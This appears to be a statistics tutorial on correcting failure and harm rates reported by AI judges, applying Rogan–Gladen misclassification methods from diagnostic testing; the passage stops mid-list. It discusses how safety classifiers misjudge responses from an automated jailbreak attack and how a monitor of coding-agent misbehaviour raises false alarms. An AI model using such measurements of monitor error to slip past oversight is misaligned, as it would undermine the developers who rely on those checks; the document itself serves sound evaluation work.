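# Correcting failure and harm rates reported by AI judges with misclassification methods from diagnostic testing

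## What a judge-reported failure rate measures

Developers of large language models want to know how often their models give harmful, false or otherwise unacceptable responses. Expert review is slow and expensive, so many developers use another language model, called the judge, to mark each response as a failure or as acceptable. They then report the share of responses marked as failures in a paper, benchmark table or safety report, often as a single percentage.

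AI judges flag some acceptable responses and pass some bad ones, so a failure rate computed from their verdicts reflects both the failures of the model under study and the errors of the judge. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, because the share of people who test positive is not the same as the share who are ill. They have corrected for it since the 1970s, most famously with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Since late 2025, researchers have applied the same methods to AI judges.

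### Many verdicts, few expert labels

In *Who's in Charge?*, a typical case, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1,499,397 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A weaker model screened out most of them as irrelevant, and a stronger one, the judge, graded the remaining 110,233 on scales from "none" to "severe". The judge found severe potential for "reality distortion", as when the assistant confirms a delusion, in 0.076% of all conversations. To check the judge, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, for 350 ratings in total. The judge matched 74% of these ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%.

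The published rate comes entirely from the judge's raw outputs on about one and a half million conversations, with no correction based on the set of 50. Fiedler (2026) writes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that reporting raw judge outputs without correction or confidence intervals has become standard practice.

Some reports word the result carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model release, estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns "would be graded as violating" the company's harassment policy, and warns that the automatic labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. The estimate comes from replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the paper on that method, uses the misbehaviour rate in the replayed conversations directly as its prediction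 of the rate after release, then checks the prediction by applying the same measurement procedure to real traffic. This is a good test of whether the replay resembles real use, but it does not test the judge, because a judge that flags too much will do so both before and after release.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 responses, and an expert who read them all would label 200 as failures. Here, a "true" failure is one that this expert would label as a failure, even if a second expert would disagree. The choice of expert matters because the clinicians who rated mental-health responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

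| | Failure by expert's label | No failure by expert's label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 170 | 294 | 464 |
| Judge passes | 30 | 9,506 | 9,536 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The true rate π, which epidemiologists call the prevalence, is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. The apparent rate p is the share that the judge flags, which is 464 out of 10,000, or 4.64%. Reporting the judge's figure as the failure rate would give a number more than twice the true rate.

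Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags a true failure, here 170/200 = 0.85. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes a response that is not a failure, here 9,506/9,800 = 0.97. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950, combines the two as Se + Sp − 1, here 0.82. It equals the share of true failures the judge flags (85%) minus the share of other responses it flags (3%), so it is zero for a judge that flags both groups at the same rate and one for a perfect judge.

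Real judges range widely on this scale. Fiedler had two language models mark answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. On mathematics the better judge had a J of 0.64 to 0.67, depending on whose answers it marked. On one model's biology answers the weaker judge reached 0.09, barely distinguishable from guessing. (Fiedler counts a correct answer as the positive outcome. Switching to failures exchanges sensitivity and specificity, and J stays the same.)

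A reader who sees a flag usually wants to know how likely it is that the response is a failure. That probability is the positive predictive value, here 170/464, or 37%. The negative predictive value is the probability that a passed response is acceptable, here 9,506/9,536, or 99.7%. Machine-learning papers call the positive predictive value "precision" and sensitivity "recall".

Predictive values depend on the true rate as well as on the judge. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an extreme case, a monitor that grades coding agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Outside synthetic tests, the monitor has produced only false positives at level 4, so its positive predictive value there has so far been zero. This doesn't necessarily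 mean that the monitor is bad, because level-4 behaviour may not have occurred.

In practice, the evaluator sees only the right-hand column of the table, 464 flagged and 9,536 passed, and has to estimate the other columns from a validation sample of responses that have both a judge verdict and an expert's reference label. If the sample contains m₁ true failures and m₀ non-failures, the share of the m₁ failures that the judge flags estimates sensitivity, and the share of the m₀ non-failures that it passes estimates specificity.

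Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) provide a real example in *What Counts as Attack Success?* They ran an automated jailbreak attack against two of Meta's Llama models, and one author labelled all 1,040 responses using a written guideline, finding 48 harmful (m₁ = 48, m₀ = 992). Llama Guard 3, Meta's language model for classifying unsafe text, missed 3 of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 20 of the other 992. Its sensitivity was therefore 45/48, or 0.94, and its specificity was 972/992, or 0.98. It flagged 65 responses in all, or 6.3%, while the human labeller found 4.6% harmful.

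### From the true rate to the apparent rate

The link between the two rates follows from counting. Among N responses, πN are true failures, and the judge flags a fraction Se of them. The other (1 − π)N are not failures, and the judge wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by N gives

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp).

In the example, the two groups number 170 and 294. Epidemiologists derive the same identity from the law of total probability, as in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026). In work on LLM judges, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship.

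Collecting the terms in π turns the identity into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π.

When the true failure rate is zero, the judge still reports, on average, a failure rate equal to its false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp. A judge with a specificity of 0.97 will flag about 3% of the responses of a model that never fails. Medical surveys also report positives when no one is infected. In the HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 uninfected people. At that rate, 225 people with no infections would produce about seven positives.

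The slope of the line is J, so an imperfect judge also makes changes in the true failure rate look smaller. If developers halve the true rate in the running example from 2% to 1%, the apparent rate falls by less than a fifth, from 4.64% to 3.82%. At J = 0 the line is flat, and the apparent rate is the same whatever the true rate is.

Because false positives set a minimum for the rate a judge reports, a low reported rate also limits how often the judge can have wrongly flagged ordinary conversations. Sharma and colleagues found a rate of 0.076%, so their pipeline can hardly have wrongly flagged more than 0.076% of ordinary conversations, which implies a specificity of at least about 99.92%. Even with specificity that high, we don't know how many of the flagged conversations were false alarms. Roughly two-thirds would be if specificity were 99.95%, and none would be if it were 100%. Fifty human-rated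 conversations are too few to distinguish these two cases.

### When the apparent rate is too high

False alarms push the apparent rate up and misses pull it down, so the bias is the difference between them:

p − π = (1 − π)(1 − Sp) − π(1 − Se).

In the example, 294 false alarms minus 30 misses leave 264 surplus flags, or 2.64 percentage points. Setting the difference to zero and solving for π gives the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel:

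π = (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp).

The judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below this value and understates it when the true rate is above. For the example judge, this value is 0.03/0.18, or 16.7%.

| True rate | Apparent rate | Chance that a flagged response is a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 37% |
| 10% | 11.2% | 76% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 85% |
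| 40% | 35.8% | 95% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same threshold for accuracy. In their example, the judge correctly labels 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, so it overstates accuracy whenever the true figure is below 75%. It therefore understates the failure rate of any model that fails more than a quarter of the time and overstates the rate for models that fail less often.

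Harms are usually rare, which puts them on the overstated side for most judges. The reason is one of numbers. With a true rate of 2%, acceptable responses outnumber failures 49 to 1, and a small error rate on the large group outweighs a big error rate on the small one. Only a judge with very high specificity for its sensitivity escapes this, and Wan and colleagues happened to test one. The table below works out the rates from their counts for four automated evaluators, all applied to the same 1,040 responses with the same human-labelled rate of 4.6%. (Lexical matching, which only looks for refusal phrases, is not a language model, but the arithmetic does not care.)

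| Evaluator | Missed, of 48 | False alarms, of 992 | Apparent rate | Se | Sp | True rate at which errors cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 15.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 24.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.27 | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.4% |

The HarmBench classifier misses almost half of the harmful responses and raises few false alarms, so it understates the harm rate, while the other three evaluators overstate it. Of the four, OpenAI Moderation comes closest to the human-labelled rate, yet it found only 13 of the 48 harmful responses. Its rate is close because its 35 misses and 45 false alarms nearly cancel, which they would not do on a set of prompts with more or less harm. An apparent rate close to the true one is therefore poor evidence that a judge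 classifies responses accurately.

Developers may also deliberately choose a judge that makes one kind of error more often than the other. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests how models hold up against prompts written to defeat their safety training. Its developers chose a group of evaluators that misses 16.4% of hazardous responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. They accepted more false alarms to reduce misses, which are the more dangerous error. With these error rates, the evaluators overstate the hazard rate of any system whose true rate is below about 70%, and a perfectly safe system would have a reported hazard rate of about 38%. The benchmark's documentation cautions against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates, which seems too weak a warning for errors this large.

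### Why more responses do not help

Collecting more judge verdicts reduces sampling error, which comes from chance in which responses are sampled, but it does not reduce the bias from the judge's mistakes. That bias depends on π, Se and Sp, not on the number of responses. In the running example, the usual 95% interval around the apparent rate runs from about 4.2% to 5.1%. With a million responses, it would run from 4.60% to 4.68%. The true rate of 2% lies outside both intervals, so the larger sample only makes the wrong figure look more certain.

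Sharma and colleagues report intervals of this kind. For conversations with signs that a user had actually taken on a distorted belief, they give a rate of 0.048%, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is huge, and it doesn't account for the judge's errors.

Testing more prompts of the same kind does not average out a judge's errors, because many of them have a common cause and will recur. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored lower on hateful content than its predecessor. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translation. Wan and colleagues found that 32 of the 34 harmless responses that OpenAI Moderation flagged from one model were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

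When misbehaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can account for many of the flags. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour, a rate of 0.063%. If the monitor wrongly flagged one in every 3,000 harmless tasks, about 18 of those 34 flags would be false. Running ten times as many tasks would not reduce that share, since about 180 of roughly 340 flags would be false. To find out whether the monitor's false-alarm rate is one in 3,000 or one in 300,000, someone has to check its verdicts against expert labels, which are scarce.

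## 1978: correcting a prevalence for known test errors

An evaluator who knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true rate from the apparent one. Walter Rogan, a physician, and Beth Gladen, a statistician, published the formula for this in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). As Edwards and colleagues describe it, Rogan and Gladen first required that a procedure detect disease better than chance to count as a test, so J must be above zero. They then showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave the adjustment.

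Parts of the algebra were older. In 1956 Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb published a formula for comparing disease rates in two groups, in which the apparent difference equals the true difference multiplied by what is now called J. In 1968 Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies*, pointed out that anyone who can specify the error rates can calculate the true rates from the apparent ones. They also suggested estimating the error rates by re-examining part of the sample with much more intensive methods. These remarks came near the end of a paper about group comparisons. Rogan and Gladen worked the idea out for a single prevalence and gave the variance of the corrected estimate.

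### Inverting the identity

The derivation starts from the straight line that links the two rates:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate from both sides gives

p − (1 − Sp) = J·π,

and dividing by J gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

π̂ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

The hat on π marks an estimate, because in practice the evaluator uses the observed share of flagged responses as p. In the running example, where the judge flags 4.64% of responses with Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.97, the numerator is 0.0464 − 0.03 = 0.0164. Dividing by the denominator, 0.82, gives 0.02, the true rate of 2%.

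The same calculation is easier to follow in counts. If all 10,000 responses were acceptable, the judge would flag about 300. It flagged 464, or 164 more. Replacing an acceptable response with a failure raises the expected number of flags by 0.82, because the chance of a flag rises from 0.03 to 0.85. So 164 extra flags imply 164/0.82 = 200 failures.

The correction needs outside information. As Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, one test applied to one population yields a single free number, the count of positives, but the prevalence, sensitivity and specificity are all unknown. Two of the three have to come from another source. For example, an apparent failure rate of 4.64% is equally consistent with a perfect judge and a true rate of 4.64%, or with a judge whose specificity is 95.36% and a model that never fails.

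Correcting the rate also doesn't change any individual verdict. The evaluator learns that there are about 200 failures, but the list of flagged responses still has 464 entries, 294 of them false alarms, and still omits 30 failures. The correction relies on false alarms and misses occurring at predictable rates in a large group, so it can't identify which responses were misjudged. At most, the evaluator can use the corrected rate to calculate the positive predictive value, Se·π̂/p, which is 37% here and applies equally to every flagged response. The correction is therefore of very little use to a developer who wants to remove harmful responses from a dataset or act against particular users.

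### What the correction costs in precision

Subtracting a constant does not change how much p varies from sample to sample, but dividing by J stretches that variation. If the evaluator knows Se and Sp exactly and the judge reads n responses, the variance of the corrected rate is

Var(π̂) = p(1 − p) / (nJ²).

The standard error of the corrected rate is therefore the standard error of the apparent rate divided by J. In the running example, it grows from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 1.5% to 2.5%. This interval is wider than the one around the raw rate, but it contains the true value.

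The correction loses far more precision when the judge is weak. The three judges in the table below would all report a rate of 4.64% for 10,000 responses with a true rate of 2%, so their raw rates don't distinguish them.

| J | Se | Sp | Standard error of the corrected rate | Responses needed to bring it down to 0.21 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83% | 97.0% | 0.26 points | 15,600 |
| 0.4 | 44% | 96.2% | 0.53 points | 62,500 |
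| 0.1 | 14% | 95.6% | 2.10 points | 1,000,000 |

With the last judge, the 95% interval runs from below zero to above 6%, which is of little use for estimating a rate of 2%. The weakest judge that Fiedler measured had a J of 0.09 and would require more than 120 times as many responses as a perfect judge with the same apparent rate to give an equally narrow interval.

Correcting the rates does not restore the statistical power lost to misclassification, although Gullen and colleagues had hoped it would do so without larger samples. When the same known error rates apply to both groups, the correction multiplies both the difference between the groups and its standard error by 1/J, so a difference hidden by sampling noise is still hidden after the correction.

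### Estimates below zero or above one

For a judge that does better than chance, the expected apparent rate rises linearly with the true rate, from 1 − Sp when no response is a failure to Se when every response is. An observed p below 1 − Sp therefore produces a negative estimate, and one above Se produces an estimate greater than one. When harms are rare, the usual problem is a negative estimate. With the error rates of the MLCommons jailbreak evaluators, for instance, a reported hazard rate of 30% would be corrected to −17%.

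Chance alone can produce a negative estimate. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns in the documentation for its prevalence software that the observed share of flags in a sample often falls below its expected minimum. Suppose the example judge evaluates 1,000 responses from a model that never fails. It will flag 30 on average, but in nearly half of such samples it will flag fewer, which makes the estimate negative. Even with a true rate of 2%, a sample of 200 responses gives a negative estimate about 9% of the time. *Frequentist and Bayesian approaches to prevalence estimation using examples from Johne's disease* (Messam, Branscum and colleagues, 2008) also associates negative estimates with small samples and low rates.

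The more worrying cause is a wrong value for sensitivity or specificity. Suppose the evaluator in the running example assumes a specificity of 94% when it is really 97%. The estimate becomes (0.0464 − 0.06)/0.79, or −1.7%. A judge with a specificity of 94% would flag at least 600 of the 10,000 responses on average, and 464 is more than five standard deviations below that. The gap is too large to be due to chance, so the assumed specificity must be wrong for these responses.

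Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero, and the Bristol software does so automatically. Here that would mean reporting a 0% failure rate for a dataset with 200 failures, and readers would not know that anything was wrong. The documentation for another calculator, Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, is more useful because it describes negative estimates as inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

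Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, also treat impossible values as potentially informative. They simulated about a million surveys, and 4% of the estimates fell outside the possible range. These were all due to chance, because the simulated tests and populations were consistent by construction, and the percentage would differ under other conditions. In real data, the cause may be a mismatch between the validation study and the survey. They cite an Australian study of infection with the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* that reported only apparent rates, which would have become negative in two age groups if corrected. They suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct until someone has established whether the error rates are reliable and relevant.

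Truncating negative estimates to zero also raises averages. For the model that never fails, untruncated estimates from repeated samples of 1,000 average zero, but truncated ones average about 0.26% because negative errors no longer offset positive ones. An evaluator who plans to average over many models or kinds of harm should keep the negative values until after averaging.

### When the raw rate is the better estimate

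A corrected rate has less bias than a raw one and more variance, so it can land further from the truth. Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, took up the question of when to use the correction in a prevalence study. One way to decide is to compare mean squared errors, where the mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Writing B for the bias p − π, the two are

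- raw: B² + p(1 − p)/n
- corrected, with known error rates: p(1 − p)/(nJ²).

The corrected rate has the smaller error when

n > p(1 − p)(1/J² − 1) / B².

In the running example, this requires 31 responses. For the judges in the table above with J of 0.4 and 0.1, it requires about 330 and 6,300. The threshold also rises steeply when false alarms and misses nearly cancel. At a true rate of 15%, the example judge reports 15.3%, and the corrected rate is better than the raw rate only above about 7,000 responses. At a true rate of 16.7%, the bias is zero and the raw rate is better at any sample size.

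Evaluations with AI judges usually cover thousands of responses, so correcting will usually be worthwhile by this criterion. But the criterion assumes that Se and Sp are known exactly, which is rarely realistic.

### Where the error rates come from

Evaluators normally estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample. For an internal sample, experts label some of the responses whose failure rate the evaluator wants to know. An external sample comes from another study, such as the judge developer's own benchmark. It requires no new labels, but the evaluator has to assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new data.

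The most common internal design is two-phase sampling. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev and VanBruggen, 2012) describes this as classifying the whole sample with the imperfect method and a subset with the perfect one. A random subset is the simplest choice, but it contains few failures when failures are rare. In the running example, 500 random responses would include about ten failures, and the estimate of sensitivity would be based on those ten.

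For this reason researchers often choose the subset by test result. Reichenheim and Ponce de Leon, who wrote software for such studies, note that the reference test very often goes to everyone who tests positive and to only a fraction of those who test negative. This finds more true cases per label, but sensitivity and specificity can no longer be counted directly from the labelled subset. Suppose an expert labels all 464 flagged responses and a random 464 of the 9,536 that the judge passed. The flagged group contains 170 failures, and the sample of passed responses should contain one or two of the 30 that the judge missed. Counting directly gives a sensitivity of about 99% and a specificity of about 61%. The correct figures are 85% and 97%. The formula returns a failure rate of −57% when given the directly counted values.

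Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) compares several remedies, including re-weighting. In the example, each labelled response from the passed group represents 9,536/464, or about 20.6 responses, and counting it that many times removes the bias. The result is still noisy, since the weighted sensitivity is 89% if the expert finds one missed failure and 81% if the expert finds two.

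Sampling by true label avoids the need for the weights. A laboratory can measure sensitivity and specificity directly by running a test on stored blood from people known to be ill and people known to be healthy. The equivalent for a judge is a set of responses that experts have already sorted into failures and non-failures. But such sets tend to contain clear cases. Flor and colleagues stress that both groups must be representative of the cases on which the test will be used, because otherwise the estimated error rates do not apply.

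Only Se and Sp need to be the same in the validation sample and the study; the true rate may differ. Se and Sp often differ too, even for the same instrument. Walter and Irwig give the example of mammography, whose error rates may depend on a woman's age because breast tissue changes. OpenAI Moderation, which flagged refusals to discuss weapons in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, would presumably have a higher specificity on prompts about other subjects. Where error rates differ between the groups being compared, Edwards and colleagues recommend correcting each group with its own error rates.

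Walter and Irwig note that errors in the assumed specificity usually matter more than errors in the assumed sensitivity. The difference is very large when failures are rare. In the running example, entering a specificity of 96% or 98% instead of 97% changes the corrected rate to 0.8% or 3.2%, while a one-point error in sensitivity changes it by only about 0.02 percentage points.

### An HIV survey and 32 uninfected people

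The HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues analyse shows how much can depend on a few validation labels. The apparent rate, from 12 positives among 225 pregnant participants, was 5.3%. The error rates come from an external study of a rapid test common in the region at the time, also among pregnant people. It correctly identified 208 of 221 infected people and 31 of 32 uninfected people, so Se = 0.941 and Sp = 0.969. The corrected prevalence is

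π̂ = (0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 0.024,

or 2.4%, less than half the raw figure.

The standard error, however, is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. The 95% interval, truncated at zero, runs from 0% to 9.7%. Rogan and Gladen's paper included a variance formula for estimated error rates, which shows that about 80% of the variance here comes from the specificity estimate. The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the single false positive among the 32 uninfected people. It would be 5.7% with no false positives and −1.0% with two.

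Correcting the rate may not have reduced its mean squared error. If the true prevalence were 2.4% and the error rates were as estimated, the raw rate would have a bias of 2.9 points and a standard error of 1.5 points. Its typical error (root mean squared error) would be about 3.3 points, compared with 3.7 for the corrected rate. The corrected 2.4% is therefore little more than a guess, although the raw 5.3% is probably too high.

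Edwards and colleagues also adjusted for the 19 participants who refused the test. Those participants tended to be younger and more educated, and were more likely to report exchanging sex for cash. Weighting the tested participants to resemble the full sample raised the apparent rate to 5.4% and the corrected rate to 2.5%, with the same standard error.

A different validation sample would have reduced the standard error much more. The external study had nearly seven infected people for every uninfected one, which suits a study of sensitivity, but a survey of a rare condition needs mostly uninfected people. With the same error rates but 221 uninfected people and 32 infected ones, the standard error would have been about 2.1 points.

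## 1978 to 2020: confidence intervals when the error rates are estimated

When an evaluator estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, sampling error in both estimates affects the corrected failure rate. A confidence interval that omits this error can be far too narrow. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 variance formula includes it, but intervals based on that formula work poorly when failures are rare or the judge is weak. Statisticians have since proposed several replacements.

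Suppose the evaluator in the running example has a validation sample of 200 true failures and 400 acceptable responses. The judge flags 170 of the failures and 12 of the acceptable responses. The estimates are Se = 0.85 and Sp = 0.97, the same values as before, but they now have sampling error.

### The variance formula

All three inputs to the Rogan–Gladen estimator would come out a little differently in a new sample. The delta method, a standard way to approximate the variance of a formula, uses partial derivatives to work out how far a small error in each input moves the result. For π̂ = (p + Sp − 1)/J, the derivatives are

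- apparent rate: 1/J
- sensitivity: −(p + Sp − 1)/J² = −π/J
- specificity: 1/J − (p + Sp − 1)/J² = (1 − π)/J.

The last two simplify because p + Sp − 1 equals J·π. Each input is a proportion, so its own variance has the binomial form, such as Se(1 − Se)/m₁ for the sensitivity. If the three samples are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of the three variances, each multiplied by the square of its derivative:

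Var(π̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J².

As m₁ and m₀ grow, the second and third terms vanish, which leaves the variance for known error rates.

In the running example, the standard error is 1.05 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 2.0% ± 2.1 points. With known error rates, it was 2.0% ± 0.5 points. The table shows where the variance comes from and how wide the interval would be if the evaluator collected ten times as much of one kind of data.

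| Source of error | Share of the variance | Interval with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate, from 10,000 verdicts | 6% | ± 2.0 points |
| Sensitivity, from 200 failures | 0.3% | ± 2.1 points |
| Specificity, from 400 acceptable responses | 94% | ± 0.8 points |

Even an unlimited number of judge verdicts would leave the interval at ± 2.0 points. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit in antibody surveys, where testing more people does not shrink the interval to zero because the error rates are still uncertain.

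### Why labels on acceptable responses matter most

When failures are rare, errors in the estimated specificity affect the corrected rate far more than errors in the estimated sensitivity. One more false alarm among the 400 validation responses would lower the corrected rate by 0.3 points.

In the variance formula, the difference comes from the factors (1 − π)² and π², which are 0.96 and 0.0004 here. For a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when

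m₀/m₁ = [(1 − π)/π] · √[ Sp(1 − Sp) / (Se(1 − Se)) ],

which is about 23 to 1 in the example. Dividing the 600 labels this way, with 575 on acceptable responses and 25 on failures, would narrow the interval from ± 2.1 to ± 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues give a similar allocation rule for AI judges.

Narrowing the interval to ±0.8 points takes 4,000 labelled acceptable responses. An expert would find about that many by reading 4,080 random responses from the dataset, but those 4,080 labels would estimate the failure rate to within 0.4 points without a judge. The correction makes more sense when the evaluator can reuse labels from earlier work, which Fiedler considers possible in principle if the judge's error rates stay the same.

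Cai and colleagues suggest dealing with false positives through the study design instead, by giving everyone who tests positive an independent second test. With an AI judge, an expert reads all 464 flagged responses and finds the 170 true failures. Dividing 170 by the estimated sensitivity of 0.85 gives 200 failures, or 2.0%, and the interval is only about ± 0.3 points because specificity no longer enters the calculation. This design uses 664 labels, including the 200 validation failures, which is only 64 more than the original design.

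### When the judge raises no false alarms

A good judge may flag none of the 400 acceptable responses. The observed specificity is then 100% and the third term of the variance is zero, so the formula gives the same variance as if we knew that the judge never flags an acceptable response.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warn surgeons against the same mistake of assuming that a complication they have not yet seen has zero risk. They recommend the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about 3/n. The rule follows from the binomial distribution. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in m₀ acceptable responses is (1 − f) to the power m₀, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/m₀.

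If the judge flags none of 400 acceptable responses, the limit is 0.75%. That result is good evidence that the judge wrongly flags fewer than one acceptable response in 100, but very weak evidence that it flags fewer than one in 1,000.

How much this matters depends on the apparent rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.75% hardly changes the result for a judge that flags 30% of responses. If the judge instead flags 100 of 10,000 responses (1%), and sensitivity is still 170 out of 200, the formula gives a corrected rate of 1.2% ± 0.2 points. But if the false-alarm rate were 0.75%, the true rate would be 0.3%, far below that interval.

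For very rare harms, this method requires an impractical number of labels. Sharma and colleagues reported severe reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. To show that false alarms account for no more than a tenth of that rate, an expert would have to label about 39,500 ordinary conversations and find that the judge had flagged none of them. Having an expert check the flagged conversations would take much less work.

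A simple precaution is to avoid using an observed error rate of exactly zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a statistical model that in effect adds half a success and half a failure to each count, so a scorer that missed nothing in the calibration data does not get a sensitivity of exactly one. Its corrected difference between two experimental conditions was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7 points.

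### Where the 1978 interval fails

The 1978 interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected rate. This assumes that the errors are roughly normal and that the estimated variance is about right. Both assumptions can fail when the true rate is near zero.

In the running example, the judge is expected to flag about 12 of the 400 acceptable responses. If it happens to flag only 5, the estimated specificity is too high, which raises the corrected rate to 4.0%. The low count also reduces the estimated variance, so the interval is fairly narrow, from 2.7% to 5.4%, and excludes the true rate of 2%. If the judge flags 19 instead, the corrected rate is −0.1%, but the interval is wider, from −2.8% to 2.5%, and includes the true rate. The interval therefore tends to be narrowest when the estimate is too high.

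A COVID-19 antibody survey illustrates the problem. In April 2020 a preprint estimated that Santa Clara County, California, had more than fifty times as many coronavirus cases as official counts showed. Of about 3,300 participants, 50 tested positive for antibodies. The test had given 2 positives in 401 blood samples from before the pandemic and had detected 103 of 122 confirmed patients. Without demographic weighting, the corrected rate is 1.2%, with a normal interval from 0.3% to 2.2%. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) simulated 100,000 surveys, taking these estimates as the true values. Only 90.4% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate, and coverage fell sharply when there were fewer pre-pandemic samples or the positive rate was lower.

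Cai and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original survey, found that more negative controls largely solved the problem. In their simulations with a true rate of 1.2% and a specificity of 99.6%, the normal interval contained the true rate 88.6% of the time with 371 negative controls and 94.4% of the time with 3,324. For the real survey, an interval with guaranteed coverage ran from 0% to 2.1% with 371 controls, so the positives could all have been false. With 3,324 controls, it ran from 0.7% to 1.9%.

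The delta method also fails when J is small. It approximates the estimator with a straight line, which works only if the error in J is small compared with J. In the running example, the standard error of J is about 0.027, or 3% of its value. A judge with a J of 0.1 would have about the same standard error, but that is more than a quarter of J, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. Dividing by 0.05 gives a result three times as large as dividing by 0.15. The formula gives an interval of roughly 2% ± 20 points for such a judge, and even that is only a rough guide to the uncertainty. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* presents large-sample theory that excludes only a J of exactly zero, so it is little help when J is small and there are only a few hundred labels.

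### Exact intervals for known error rates

Calculating directly with the binomial distribution avoids the normal approximation. According to Hársfalvi's *Handling misclassification in statistical analysis* (2025), Jenő Reiczigel and colleagues were the first to do this for prevalence with an imperfect test, in 2010. Their method amounts to finding an exact interval for the apparent rate, meaning one with at least 95% coverage at any sample size, and converting both ends with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

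That guarantee holds only if the evaluator knows sensitivity and specificity. Ausvet's online calculator offers these intervals and states this condition. In the running example, where the error rates are estimated from 200 and 400 labelled responses, such an interval contains the true rate only about 37% of the time, because the source of error it accounts for makes up 6% of the variance.

A cruder mistake is to calculate the corrected rate's standard error as √(π̂(1 − π̂)/n), as if the rate had been observed directly. This also leaves out the division by J. In the running example, the resulting interval would cover the true rate about 72% of the time if the error rates were known and about 21% of the time if they were estimated.

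### The Lang–Reiczigel interval

In 2014 Zsolt Lang and Reiczigel published an interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates and holds up better in small samples. It keeps the 1978 variance formula but adds a few imaginary observations to each sample, so that no estimated proportion is exactly zero or one. For a 95% interval, z = 1.96 and z² = 3.84, and the steps are:

1. Add z²/2, or 1.92, flagged responses and the same number of passed ones to the judge's verdicts. This gives ñ = n + 3.84 and p̃ = (np + 1.92)/ñ.
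2. Add one flagged and one passed response to each half of the validation sample. The new sensitivity is (m₁·Se + 1)/(m₁ + 2), the new specificity is (m₀·Sp + 1)/(m₀ + 2), and the new sample sizes are m₁ + 2 and m₀ + 2.
3. Calculate the Rogan–Gladen estimate π̃ from these adjusted values.
4. Calculate a shift, again from the adjusted values: d = 2z²·[π̃·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ − (1 − π̃)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀].
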